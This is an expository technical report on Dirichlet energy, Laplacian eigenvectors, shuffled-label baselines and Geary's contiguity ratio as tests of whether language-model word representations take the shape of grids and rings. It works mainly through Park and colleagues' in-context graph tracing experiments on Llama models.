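# Dirichlet energy and spectral alignment scores for testing graph-shaped neural representations

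## Graphs, activations and the scores that compare them

Dirichlet energy and spectral alignment scores are numerical tests of whether a neural network's internal representations of a set of concepts have the shape of a particular graph. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, such as twelve months in a ring or sixteen words in a four-by-four grid. Hall used the underlying mathematics to draw graphs in 1970, as Koren (2005) recounts in *Drawing Graphs by Eigenvectors*. Researchers later applied it to language models because they kept finding such shapes in the models' representations. Some models represent the days of the week around a circle, and Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, found that a model reading a long random walk over a grid of unrelated words comes to represent those words in a grid. A plot can suggest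 such a shape, but a score measures how closely the representations match it, so the match can be compared with what would be expected by chance.

### From a text to one vector per word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector at one token position after one layer is an activation. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, index each activation by its layer, training checkpoint, text and position in that text, so there are many of them. Even in one layer of one finished model, the word "apple" has a different activation each time it occurs, because different words come before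 it.

Comparing activations with a graph requires a single vector for each node. Park and colleagues take the mean of a word's activations at one layer over all its occurrences in the 50 most recent tokens. Since 50 tokens can easily miss a word, they run as many prompts as the graph has nodes and start each walk from a different node. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 50-token window. The mean activations form the rows of an n × d matrix H, where n is the number of words and d is the number of entries in each activation.

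The researcher supplies the concept graph, since H does not contain one. Its edges join the concepts that should lie close together if the hypothesis is right. "Arranged like the graph" can mean several things, and each score tests a different one. Dirichlet energy tests whether neighbouring words lie close together. Overlap with the graph's low eigenvectors tests whether the main directions of variation among the words follow the graph's broad layout. Distance correlation tests whether the distances between all pairs of words grow with the number of steps between their nodes.

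### The Laplacian and the energy

Take a chain of four words that Park and colleagues use as an illustration: apple, car, bird, water, with an edge between each word and the next. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The degree matrix D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, which for the chain comes to:

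```
          apple  car  bird  water
apple       1    −1     0     0
car        −1     2    −1     0
bird        0    −1     2    −1
water       0     0    −1     1
```

Suppose first that each word has a single number instead of a vector, and write the numbers as x. Multiplying out xᵀLx gives each node's degree times its squared number, minus twice the product xᵢxⱼ for each edge. A node's degree counts the edges that touch it, so the squared terms can be dealt out to the edges, one from each end. Every edge then holds xᵢ² + xⱼ² − 2xᵢxⱼ, and therefore

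xᵀLx = Σ over edges of (xᵢ − xⱼ)².

For vectors, the same identity holds in each of the d columns of H, and adding up the columns gives the Dirichlet energy:

E(H) = tr(HᵀLH) = Σ over edges of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The lecture chapter *Spectral Graph Drawing* offers a physical picture: put identical springs along the edges, and a drawing is better the less it stretches them.

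On the chain, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 have energy 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If we swap the numbers on car and bird, the energy rises to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Only the placement of the numbers on the graph has changed.

The raw energy falls to zero if every word has the same vector, and to a quarter if all the vectors shrink by half, so a low or falling energy may have nothing to do with the graph. Dividing by a measure of overall spread corrects for the shrinking. Papers also differ in how they count edges. Park and colleagues write the energy as a sum over all ordered pairs i, j, which counts each edge twice, but their appendix equates it with xᵀLx, which counts each edge once. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also uses the double sum, while *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) adds a factor of ½ to cancel the repetition. The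 factor doesn't affect which arrangement scores best, but it matters when comparing raw energies from different papers. This report counts each edge once.

### Why slow waves draw a ring

An eigenvector v of L is a pattern of values over the nodes that L only rescales, so Lv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If v has length 1, then vᵀLv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the energy of the pattern. Patterns with small eigenvalues change little from a node to its neighbour. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, call these patterns smooth or low-frequency signals on the graph.

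On a ring these patterns are ordinary waves. Number the nodes of a 16-node ring from 0 to 15. As Spielman (2004), in *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications*, shows for a ring of any size, the eigenvectors are

sin(2πku/16) and cos(2πku/16), with eigenvalue 2 − 2cos(2πk/16),

where u is the node and k the number of full waves that fit around the ring. Spielman's advice is to see this by plotting. Use the two waves with k = 1 as the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the sixteen nodes land at equal intervals on a circle. The two neighbours of any node sit symmetrically on either side of it, so their midpoint lies on the same radius, a little nearer the centre, at cos(22.5°) = 0.924 of the way out. The Laplacian takes twice the node's position and subtracts the positions of its two neighbours. What remains points along the same radius and has 2 − 2 × 0.924 = 0.152 times the length,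 which is exactly the eigenvalue.

For k from 1 to 8, the eigenvalues are 0.152, 0.586, 1.235, 2, 2.765, 3.414, 3.848 and 4. Each of the first seven has two patterns, a sine and a cosine. The eighth has only one, which flips sign at every step and has the highest possible energy. The constant pattern, whose eigenvalue is 0, brings the total to sixteen.

The slowest pair of waves draws the ring because it stretches the edges least while keeping the nodes apart. *Spectral Graph Drawing* states the general version as a theorem. Among all drawings whose coordinates have mean zero, length 1 and no correlation with one another, the one with the least energy uses the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, called the low eigenvectors. This drawing is the spectral layout. Without the mean-zero condition, one coordinate would be the constant pattern, which has the same value at every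 node. If the two coordinates could be correlated, both could be the same wave, and the ring would fold flat onto a line. Faster waves also fail to draw the ring properly. With k = 2, for example, the drawing winds around the circle twice, and opposite nodes of the ring land on the same spot.

Because the sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue, any rotation of the pair gives an equally valid pair of eigenvectors, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two a network has learned.

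### One matrix behind the three scores

We subtract the average row of H from every row, so that the word vectors have mean zero, and keep the name H for the result. The entry Kᵢⱼ of the Gram matrix K = HHᵀ is the inner product of the vectors for words i and j. The diagonal entry Kᵢᵢ is the squared distance of word i from the mean, so tr(K) is the total spread of the words. All three kinds of score are functions of K and the graph.

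The energy tr(HᵀLH) equals tr(KL), because moving a factor from the front of a product to the back doesn't change the trace. Centring the vectors doesn't change the energy, which depends only on the differences between them. Dividing the energy by tr(K) gives the energy per unit variance. Koren instead divides by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of nodes, as do Lepori and colleagues, which gives the edge share. Koren proves that this sum equals n times tr(K), so the edge share is the energy per unit variance divided by n, and the two scores carry the same information. On the chain, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 have a total spread of 5 and an all-pairs sum of 20, which gives an energy per unit variance of 0.6 and an edge share of 0.15.

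For the eigenvector scores, let Z be the matrix whose columns are the k low eigenvectors, each of length 1. The variance they capture is

tr(KZZᵀ) / tr(K),

which is 1 if the words vary only along these slow patterns and 0 if they do not vary along them at all. Wang and colleagues compute a ratio of the same form, with the gradients of the training loss in place of the word vectors, and build from it a measure that they call Concept Energy. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with Dirichlet energy.

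Principal component analysis, the usual way of plotting activations, can also be computed from K. It finds the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In Park and colleagues' formulation, the words' positions along these directions are, up to scale, the eigenvectors of K with the largest eigenvalues. A plot of the first two components therefore resembles the spectral layout when the top eigenvectors of K match the low eigenvectors of L, and subspace overlap measures how closely they match. The comparison excludes the constant eigenvector of L because centring has already removed it.

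Distance correlation uses the distance between every pair of words, which can be computed from K: ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Lepori and colleagues take the ordinary correlation between the unsquared distances ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ and the Manhattan distances between the corresponding grid positions. On a full grid, the Manhattan distance is the number of edges on the shortest route between two positions.

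Because all three scores are computed from K, good results on all of them are not three independent pieces of evidence. Rotating all the vectors together leaves K unchanged, so none of the scores depends on which directions of the activation space the model uses. The scores can still disagree sharply. One example compares two arrangements of sixteen words, a perfect circle and a circle that winds around twice, both scored against a 16-node ring.

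| Arrangement | Energy per unit variance | Variance captured by the two low eigenvectors | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, once around | 0.152 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Circle, twice around | 0.586 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Average over random labels | 2.133 | 0.133 | 0 |

The double circle has an energy far below chance because neighbours lie close together, even though words from opposite sides of the ring coincide. Even the perfect circle has a distance correlation below 1. A straight line across a circle is shorter than the path around it, so the largest distances are too small.

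### What random labels would score

The bottom row of that table is the shuffled-label baseline, which comes from assigning the same sixteen vectors to the nodes at random and recomputing the score. Repeating this many times shows what values the score takes when the placement of the words is unrelated to the graph.

The mean of the edge share needs no simulation. Call the sum of squared distances over all pairs S, and pick any edge of the graph. After a random deal, the two vectors at its ends are equally likely to be any of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected squared distance across the edge is S divided by the number of pairs. Adding up the edges multiplies this by their number. Shuffling leaves S itself unchanged, so dividing by it gives

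mean edge share = (number of edges) / (number of pairs).

The result is exact for any set of vectors of any dimension, as long as the vectors are not all identical. The chain has 3 edges and 6 pairs, so its baseline is 0.5, compared with 0.15 for the evenly spaced numbers.

The energy per unit variance is n times the edge share, so its mean under shuffling is 16 × 0.133 = 2.133 for the 16-node ring. Shuffling also makes all patterns with mean zero equally likely to carry the spread. There are n − 1 independent patterns of this kind, so k of them capture k/(n − 1) of the variance on average, or 2/15 for two patterns on sixteen nodes. Wang and colleagues give the corresponding result for a random subspace, which captures a share equal to its rank divided by the full dimension. The denominator here is n − 1 because centring removes one dimension. The mean distance correlation is exactly zero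 because each graph distance is equally likely to fall on any pair of words.

The baseline and minimum of the edge share both vary from graph to graph. The minimum over all arrangements is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue divided by n.

| Concept graph | Edges | Pairs | Mean edge share, random labels | Lowest possible edge share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-node ring | 16 | 120 | 0.133 | 0.010 |
| 16-node line | 15 | 120 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
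| 4×4 grid | 24 | 120 | 0.200 | 0.037 |
| 5×5 grid | 40 | 300 | 0.133 | 0.015 |

An edge share of 0.133 is a third below chance on a 4×4 grid but exactly at chance on a 16-node ring or a 5×5 grid, so raw values cannot be compared across graphs. Dividing each value by its graph's baseline helps but does not make them fully comparable, because the best possible score is 18 per cent of the baseline on the 4×4 grid and 7 per cent on the ring.

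The mean is also not enough to judge a single result. Suppose that fifteen of the sixteen words have identical vectors and one word is far from the rest. Only edges that touch the odd word have any length, so the edge share on a 4×4 grid is that word's number of neighbours divided by 15. If the word is at a corner, it has two neighbours and the score is 0.133, well under the mean of 0.200, even though the vectors contain no grid. The full set of shuffled values shows that such a low score can easily occur by chance, because a quarter of all random shuffles put the odd word at a corner.

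## Dirichlet energy of word representations on a 4×4 grid

Dirichlet energy came into language-model research through an experiment by Park and colleagues in which a model arranged unrelated words into a grid. A plot can show the grid at one moment, but they also wanted to know how it develops as the model reads, and whether it forms before or after the model gets good at the task. For that they needed a number they could compute at every length of text.

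### The graph tracing task

The sixteen words are apple, bird, car, egg, house, milk, plane, opera, box, sand, sun, mango, rock, math, code and phone. Park and colleagues place them at random on a 4×4 grid and join each word to the words directly beside, above and below it, which gives 24 edges. A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a neighbour, with an equal chance for each. The visited words form a text of about 1,400 words, with stretches such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Park and colleagues feed this text, which doesn't mention a grid, to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers.

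Park and colleagues also use a ring of 10 words and a hexagonal lattice of 30. For the ring, they draw random pairs of neighbouring words and write the pairs one after another, rather than taking a continuous walk. The last word of one pair and the first word of the next are therefore usually not neighbours.

Graph tracing is the task of predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues measure success by "rule following accuracy", which adds up the probability that the model gives to every neighbour of the current word:

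accuracy at step t = Σ over neighbours w of the current word of p(w | text so far).

On the chain apple, car, bird, water, a model's accuracy after reading "car" is the total probability it assigns to "apple" and "bird". If it assigns all its probability to "bird" and none to "apple", it still scores 1. High accuracy therefore requires the model to learn at least one neighbour of each word, but not the whole graph.

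The average word on the 4×4 grid has three neighbours, so a model that guesses evenly among the sixteen words has an accuracy of about 3/16, or 18.8 per cent. The blogger jackransome measured about 89 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) also reproduced the experiment and reports about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 tokens.

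Averaging activations over the last 50 tokens includes more occurrences of some words than others, because a random walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours. In 50 tokens of a single walk, a corner word occurs about twice and each of the four inner words about four times. Park and colleagues reduce the problem by running sixteen walks at once. Arditi uses the last 200 tokens instead, and jackransome averages the last four occurrences of each word, which gives every word the same weight once it has appeared four times.

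### Energy falls before accuracy rises

Park and colleagues compute the energy of the mean activations at layers 18 and 30 for each context length (the number of tokens the model has read so far). On the grid, the ring and the hexagonal lattice, energy falls as the context grows and reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to climb steeply. They also found that the energy minimum comes before the climb in accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google.

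The later layers matter here because the earlier ones still reflect the words' ordinary meanings. One ring consists of fruit and vegetable names, with apple and orange far apart on the ring. At layer 6 the two words are fairly close together in the plot, but by about layer 26 they are at opposite ends.

Park and colleagues conclude from the order of events that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions, and that the new arrangement allows it to perform well. The curves don't establish the second claim, because energy could still fall first if some other process in the model produced both the arrangement and the predictions. Arditi proposes such a process, a circuit that recalls which word followed which.

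The timing also raises a measurement problem. Park and colleagues fit two straight lines to the accuracy curve to find where it turns upwards, and for a 16-node grid the fit puts the turn at about 26 tokens. If energy reaches its minimum shortly before that, it does so while the 50-token window is still filling up. Each word's mean activation is then an average over a growing number of occurrences, and averages over more occurrences are less noisy. Suppose that the activations of one word scatter around their true mean with total variance σ², and that the occurrences are independent. The expected squared distance between the measured means of words i and j is

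(squared distance between the true means) + σ²(1/mᵢ + 1/mⱼ),

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the numbers of occurrences. With sixteen walks, each word has one occurrence at a context length of 1 and about 26 at a context length of 26. The noise term shrinks to about a twenty-sixth of its first value, and the raw energy falls with it, even if the true means do not move at all. This effect ends at 50 tokens, when the window stops growing. It therefore can't account for the grid in the plots, which becomes clearer between 200 and 1,400 tokens, but it could account for part of the early fall in energy.

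### The collapse problem

The energy is zero when every word has the same vector, which Park and colleagues call the trivial solution. A model that stopped distinguishing the words would therefore have the lowest possible energy without representing the grid.

They first reply that the representations did not collapse. The words appear as distinct points in the plots, the model predicts well, and the energy never reaches zero. This evidence rules out a complete collapse but not a partial one. Plotting software fits the axes to the points, so a grid shrunk to a tenth of its size looks the same, although its energy is a hundredth of what it was.

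Their second reply is to standardise the activations before computing the energy, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Park and colleagues write that a collapsed representation would then have infinite energy. Strictly, its energy would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but either way a collapsed representation could no longer get a good score. They describe the standardised curves as qualitatively similar to the originals but noisier, especially on the ring.

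The approximate ranges of the two sets of plots for Llama-3.1-8B show how much smaller the standardised fall is.

| Graph | Words | "Normalised" energy | Highest ÷ lowest | Standardised energy | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 16 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 5 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 1.4 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 5 | 0.205 to 0.235 | 1.1 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 30 | 0.005 to 0.025 | 5 | 0.045 to 0.065 | 1.4 |

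Energy varies by a factor of about five in the main plots and by less than half that after standardising. A general shrinkage of the distances between words would explain the difference, because standardising removes such shrinkage. But standardising also dilutes real structure, for a reason given precisely in the next section, so the smaller factor does not prove that most of the original fall in energy was shrinkage.

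Park and colleagues label the energy in their main plots "normalised" but do not give the divisor. It cannot be the sum of squared distances over all pairs, because dividing by that sum would give at least 0.037 for any arrangement of words on a 4×4 grid, and the plotted values go down to about 0.01.

Lepori and colleagues provide better evidence against collapse, using the edge share. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 4×4 and 5×5 grids and on lines of 16 and 25 words. The edge share generally fell as the context grew. In their example, from a late layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a 5×5 grid, they averaged over 50 random placements of the words. Shrinking all the vectors leaves the edge share unchanged, so shrinkage can't explain the fall. In some combinations of model and graph, however, the structure appeared early and then degraded.

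### Five versions of the energy

Researchers use at least five versions of the energy, and each also depends on something besides how the words are arranged on the graph. In the table, dᵢ is the number of neighbours of word i, h̄ is the mean of the word vectors, and s_c is the standard deviation of coordinate c across the words.

| Version | Formula | What can change it without moving any word to another node |
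|---|---|---|
| Raw energy | Σ over edges of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² | Making all the vectors longer or shorter |
| Standardised energy | Σ over edges and coordinates of (hᵢc − hⱼc)² / s_c² | Noise in coordinates that barely vary; rotating the vectors |
| Energy per unit variance | Σ over edges of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over words of ‖hᵢ − h̄‖² | Adding variance unrelated to the graph |
| Edge share | Σ over edges of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over pairs of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² | Adding variance unrelated to the graph |
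| Degree-normalised energy | Σ over edges of ‖hᵢ/√dᵢ − hⱼ/√dⱼ‖² | Making all the vectors longer or shorter; adding the same vector to every word |

In Park and colleagues' plots of the grid task, the words spread over about 1 unit along the first principal component at layer 0 and about 30 units at layer 30. Squared distances grow by a factor of several hundred between those layers, so comparing the layers' raw energies would reveal almost nothing about the grid.

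Energy per unit variance removes the scale but counts all variance equally. Suppose that a fraction f of the total spread forms a perfect spectral layout of the 4×4 grid, and that the rest lies in other directions and has nothing to do with the graph. The layout has an energy per unit variance of 0.586. The unrelated part averages 3.2, the value for random labels, so the expected total is

0.586f + 3.2(1 − f).

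With f = 0.3 this comes to 2.42, only a quarter below chance, even though the words might form a perfect grid in a plot of the first two components. A score near chance therefore does not show that the grid is missing, and the same is true of the edge share.

Standardising makes the dilution worse. Dividing by the standard deviation in each coordinate gives all 4,096 coordinates of a Llama-3.1-8B activation the same total spread. The standardised energy is then proportional to the plain average of the coordinates' separate energies per unit variance, whereas the ordinary energy per unit variance weights each coordinate by its share of the spread. In an extreme case, two coordinates might hold a perfect grid and 90 per cent of the spread, while the other 4,094 hold unrelated noise. The weighted average would be 0.85, far below the chance level of 3.2, but the plain average would be 3.199,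 almost the same as chance. Real activations distribute a grid over many more than two coordinates, which limits this effect, but it can still make standardised curves flatter and noisier.

Degree normalisation corrects for some words having more neighbours than others. On a ring, where every word has two neighbours, it only rescales the energy by a constant. On a grid, it also changes which arrangements have zero energy. If all sixteen words share one vector v, the raw energy is zero but the degree-normalised energy is 0.18‖v‖², because the formula divides the vector by a different number at a corner than in the middle. The normalised energy is zero when each word's vector is a shared vector multiplied by the square root of that word's number of neighbours. A researcher who uses this version should first remove the part of the vectors that follows this pattern, instead of the mean.

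Yang and colleagues use a Laplacian normalised in this way, after weighting each edge by how often the walk visits the words at its two ends. An edge between two inner words of the 4×4 grid then counts about 2.7 times (16/6) as much as an edge at a corner. To compare layers, they also scale the whole matrix of word vectors so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. This removes differences of scale, but unless the vectors have already been centred, the sum includes the mean shared by all the words, and a large mean would make the energy look small.

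### Geary's contiguity ratio

Geographers had met the same problem long before. In 1954 the Irish statistician Roy Geary wanted to know whether a quantity measured in each county of a country, such as income, is more alike in adjoining counties than in counties that do not touch. His answer, the contiguity ratio or Geary's C, compares squared differences between neighbours with the overall variance:

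C = (n − 1) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / (2W Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here xᵢ is the value in county i, wᵢⱼ is 1 if counties i and j are adjacent and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all wᵢⱼ. Unwin writes in *Geary's contiguity ratio* (1996) that Geary proposed the ratio both as a direct measure of spatial pattern and as a check on regressions, where the errors in neighbouring counties should be unrelated.

If we replace counties with words, and the single value with a vector, the sum on top becomes twice the Dirichlet energy and W becomes twice the number of edges, so

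C = (n − 1) / (2 × number of edges) × energy per unit variance.

The mean energy per unit variance over random shuffles of the labels is 2 × (number of edges) / (n − 1), which is the inverse of the factor in front of the formula for Geary's C. Geary's C is therefore the energy per unit variance divided by its mean over shuffles, so the average C for shuffled labels is always 1. The evenly spaced numbers on the four-word chain have C = 0.3. On the 4×4 grid, C is the energy per unit variance divided by 3.2, and its lowest possible value is 0.18.

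This link means that existing significance tests for Geary's C can be applied to the energy. According to USGS's *Geary's contiguity ratio (Geary's c)* (2020), the ratio can be tested with or without assumptions about how the data are distributed. A permutation test needs no such assumption, which suits activations. Its p-value is the probability of a score this low if the labels had nothing to do with the vectors. It is calculated from the shuffled-label baseline as the number of shuffles with a C at least as low as the true one, plus 1, divided by the total number of shuffles plus 1. With 999 shuffles, it cannot be smaller than 0.001. The R package spdep includes a version of the test for a whole map, described in R Documentation's *geary.mc*. A companion function computes a separate value for each place from its squared differences from its neighbours. R Documentation's *localC* recommends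 caution with the resulting p-values because they depend on the number of permutations. On a grid of words, the local version would show which words lie far from their neighbours, and whether a single outlying word produces the whole score.

Park and colleagues compare energies at different context lengths, which shows that the energy falls but not how far below chance it ends up. A permutation test at each length would show how far, but it would not establish that the words form a grid. Suppose the eight words in the left half of a 4×4 grid all have one vector and the eight in the right half have another. Only the four edges that cross the middle have nonzero length, and C is 0.31. Of the 6,435 ways to split sixteen words into two groups of eight, only the left–right and top–bottom splits score this low, so the p-value is about 0.0003. The result would be highly significant even though the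 vectors only divide the words into two halves.

### Copying as an explanation of the accuracy

A model could trace the graph without representing it, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating whatever came next. Park and colleagues call this the memorisation solution and build two baselines from it. The first assumes that the model is always right about a word it has seen once and always wrong about a word it has not seen. If each word of the context is an independent draw from n words, the probability that a given word has appeared in l draws is

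p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

The second baseline requires two sightings, so it subtracts the probability of exactly one:

p₂ = p₁ − l(1/n)((n − 1)/n)^(l − 1).

For a grid of 25 words, the first baseline reaches an accuracy of 0.5 after 17 tokens and 0.9 after 57. The second reaches 0.9 after 96 tokens.

Park and colleagues compared both baselines with Llama-3.1-8B on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, and neither fitted. Plotted against the logarithm of the context length, the model's accuracy rises very slowly at first and then suddenly much faster, whereas the baselines' accuracy rises smoothly. On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words, the model does worse than both baselines. The researchers take this as a sign that the model may be using a different process.

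The comparison rules out perfect copying after seeing a word once or twice. Using a random walk strengthens that conclusion, because a walk doubles back far more often than independent draws would. On a 5×5 grid, the third word of a walk matches the first 31 per cent of the time, while the formula gives an 8 per cent chance that the two preceding draws include a given word. A perfect copier would therefore do even better early on than the first baseline, so the model's slow start would fit perfect copying even less well.

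A model that copies imperfectly might have little confidence at first and become more confident as the same word pairs recur. Its accuracy would then rise slowly at first and could stay below both baselines. Park and colleagues' formulas do not cover this case because they allow only complete success or complete failure on each word.

The baselines also do not test geometry. They predict a probability of success and contain no vectors, so they have no energy to compare with the model's. How closely a model matches the first baseline therefore does not show whether its activations contain a grid. Park and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that copying would not explain the reorganised representations. A baseline that tested geometry would have to produce its own vectors, as Arditi's simulation does by averaging each word with its neighbours.

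### The energy-minimisation hypothesis

Park and colleagues' explanation is that the model "internally runs an energy minimization process" as it searches for the structure of the data. They relate this to earlier theoretical work in which small models, given input examples of a simple task such as linear regression, in effect run an optimisation algorithm on those examples. Their formal hypothesis is only that the energy E(H(ℓ, t)) decays as t grows, where H(ℓ, t) is the matrix of word representations at layer ℓ after t tokens.

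The informal version of the hypothesis describes a mechanism, but the formal version predicts only that Dirichlet energy falls. The energy would also fall if the model merely mixed each word with its neighbours, or if all the distances shrank. Because the formal version does not specify a normalisation, a gradual collapse of the representations would satisfy it as well as a grid would.

Park and colleagues connect the hypothesis to the sudden rise in accuracy by considering a model that has learned only some of the edges. Suppose it has learned edges within the left and right halves of the grid but none between them. It can then reach zero energy by giving all the words on the left one vector and all the words on the right another. These vectors show which words are connected but not how they are arranged. Low energy requires a layout that reflects the graph only when the known edges link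 most of the words into one connected piece.

In physics, percolation theory describes how a large connected piece of a graph appears abruptly as edges are added at random. Park and colleagues suggest that the bend in the accuracy curve may be such a transition, because it moves to longer contexts as a power law in the size of the grid. They call the analogy loose and estimate that a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by at least a factor of 100.

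Yongyi Yang and Hidenori Tanaka, who worked on the original paper, later joined Wei Hu in arguing that falling energy is a consequence, not the cause. They point out that the hypothesis does not explain why a model would minimise energy. The energy also does not approach zero, as it should if the model were minimising it, since solutions with zero energy are easy to find.

The hypothesis predicts the leading principal components of the representations as well as a falling energy curve. Park and colleagues prove that if the representations minimise energy while keeping a fixed minimum spread in several directions, these components must be the low eigenvectors of the graph.

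## Principal components compared with graph eigenvectors on three lattices

Dirichlet energy is a single number, so very different arrangements of the words can have the same value. Park and colleagues test a more specific prediction, which follows from the theorem about principal components, on a grid, a ring and a hexagonal lattice.

### The minimum-energy theorem

The proof starts by splitting the matrix H of word vectors into separate patterns. The singular value decomposition writes H as a sum of patterns over the words, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each pattern has length 1, is at right angles to all the others, and comes with its own direction in activation space and a size σₖ, called a singular value. The directions are also at right angles to one another, so the cross terms in the energy cancel and leave

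E(H) = Σ σₖ² (uₖᵀLuₖ).

Each pattern therefore adds its own energy, multiplied by its squared size.

In Theorem B.1, Park and colleagues consider matrices whose i-th singular value is at least bᵢ for each i from 1 to s, where b₁ > b₂ > … > bₛ are fixed positive numbers. If H has the least energy of all these matrices, its principal components are the low eigenvectors of the graph, in order of increasing eigenvalue.

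Increasing a singular value can never reduce the energy, so the proof first sets each one to its lower bound, or to zero if it has no bound. The next step is to choose the patterns. A 1949 theorem by Ky Fan shows that the total energy of any m patterns at right angles is at least the sum of the m smallest eigenvalues of L. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues reach this limit for every m, so they also minimise the weighted sum, in which earlier patterns count for more. The constant pattern, which has no energy, gets the largest singular value, and the slowest wave gets the next largest. Finally, principal component analysis subtracts the mean, which removes the constant pattern and leaves the slowest wave as the first component.

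For example, the chain of four words has eigenvalues 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. With lower bounds of 3, 2 and 1, the squared sizes are 9, 4 and 1, and the least possible energy is 9 × 0 + 4 × 0.586 + 1 × 2 = 4.34. Swapping the last two patterns would raise the energy to 4 × 2 + 1 × 0.586 = 8.59.

The constant pattern accounts for the first bound, so s bounds determine only s − 1 principal components, one fewer than Park and colleagues state. A two-dimensional layout therefore needs three bounds.

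Without any bounds, the matrix with the least energy is zero everywhere. With only one bound, every word gets the same vector. Fixing the total variance of the centred vectors isn't enough either, because all of the variance can lie in a single pattern that changes slowly across the graph. On a 4×4 grid, the four words in each column could then share one vector, so the vectors would not distinguish the rows. The bounds force the vectors to vary in further directions, and the graph determines which patterns fill those directions. However, the theorem assumes the bounds and does not explain what would enforce them inside a language model.

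Other constraints against collapse lead to the same patterns in different proportions, so the proportions in a measured representation depend on the constraint as well as the graph. Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning*, trained networks to represent the states of an environment. The graph has an edge between two states if one action leads from one to the other. Their training objective penalises distance between successive states and rewards a large determinant of the covariance matrix, which prevents collapse. They prove that the best representation again consists of the low eigenvectors, and that the variance along each is proportional to 1/λ. If the constraint instead requires every coordinate to have variance 1, the variance is equal along all these eigenvectors.

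The theorem also holds in only one direction, so a representation can have exactly the right principal components while its energy is far above the minimum. For example, a perfect grid layout can fill the first two components while carrying only 30 per cent of the variance, and the unrelated variance then keeps the energy not far below chance. Matching components also do not show that anything in the model minimises energy, since Yang and colleagues derive the same components from attention layers that average over neighbouring words.

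### Cosines on the grid, the ring and the hexagonal lattice

Park and colleagues test the prediction by comparing the first principal component with the first low eigenvector, and the second component with the second low eigenvector. They report the cosine of the angle between each pair, where 1 is a perfect match. They ignore the sign because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. They give no chance level, so the last column below shows the average for a random direction, assuming the same numbers of words as in their main experiments (16, 10 and 30).

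| Concept graph | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.21 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.27 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.15 |

All six cosines are far above chance. The grid and hexagonal cosines come from the model's last layer, but the ring cosines come from layer 10, which Park and colleagues chose because the ring is visible there. That choice favours a high score, so the ring result is weaker evidence than the grid result.

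The cosines on the grid and the ring might fall short of 1 partly because Park and colleagues used the eigenvectors of the original graph. Yang and colleagues argue that the model in effect works with a version of the graph weighted by how often the walk visits each word. The eigenvectors of this weighted graph are slightly different. The lower cosines on the hexagonal lattice are harder to interpret because of a problem with comparing the vectors one at a time.

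### Equal eigenvalues and rotated components

On a square grid, one of the two slowest waves runs from left to right and the other from top to bottom. They have the same eigenvalue, so the graph determines only the plane that contains them, and any rotation of the pair within that plane is equally valid, as with the sine and cosine on a ring.

Suppose a model's word vectors form a perfect grid, but the first principal component runs along the diagonal. A plot of the first two components would show the grid rotated by 45°. Each component would be at 45° to its matching eigenvector, so both cosines would be 0.71. If the rotation were 90° instead, both cosines would be 0, because the first component would match the second eigenvector and the second component would match the first. In both cases, the components span the same plane as the eigenvectors, and the distances between words are unchanged.

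Theorem B.1 does not address the case of equal eigenvalues. It requires the lower bounds to be distinct, but not the eigenvalues. For a grid or a ring, its conclusion should be only that the first two components span the plane of the two low eigenvectors. When Yang and colleagues plot the eigenvectors next to Llama's components on a grid, they rotate the theoretical layouts slightly to align them with the measured one, and explain that the equal eigenvalues justify this.

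If the orientation within the plane were random, both cosines would reach 0.95 only about one time in five, even for a perfect grid. The high cosines on the grid and the ring therefore depend partly on how the eigenvectors happened to be oriented, or on how the researchers chose them, and lower cosines would not have been evidence against the theory.

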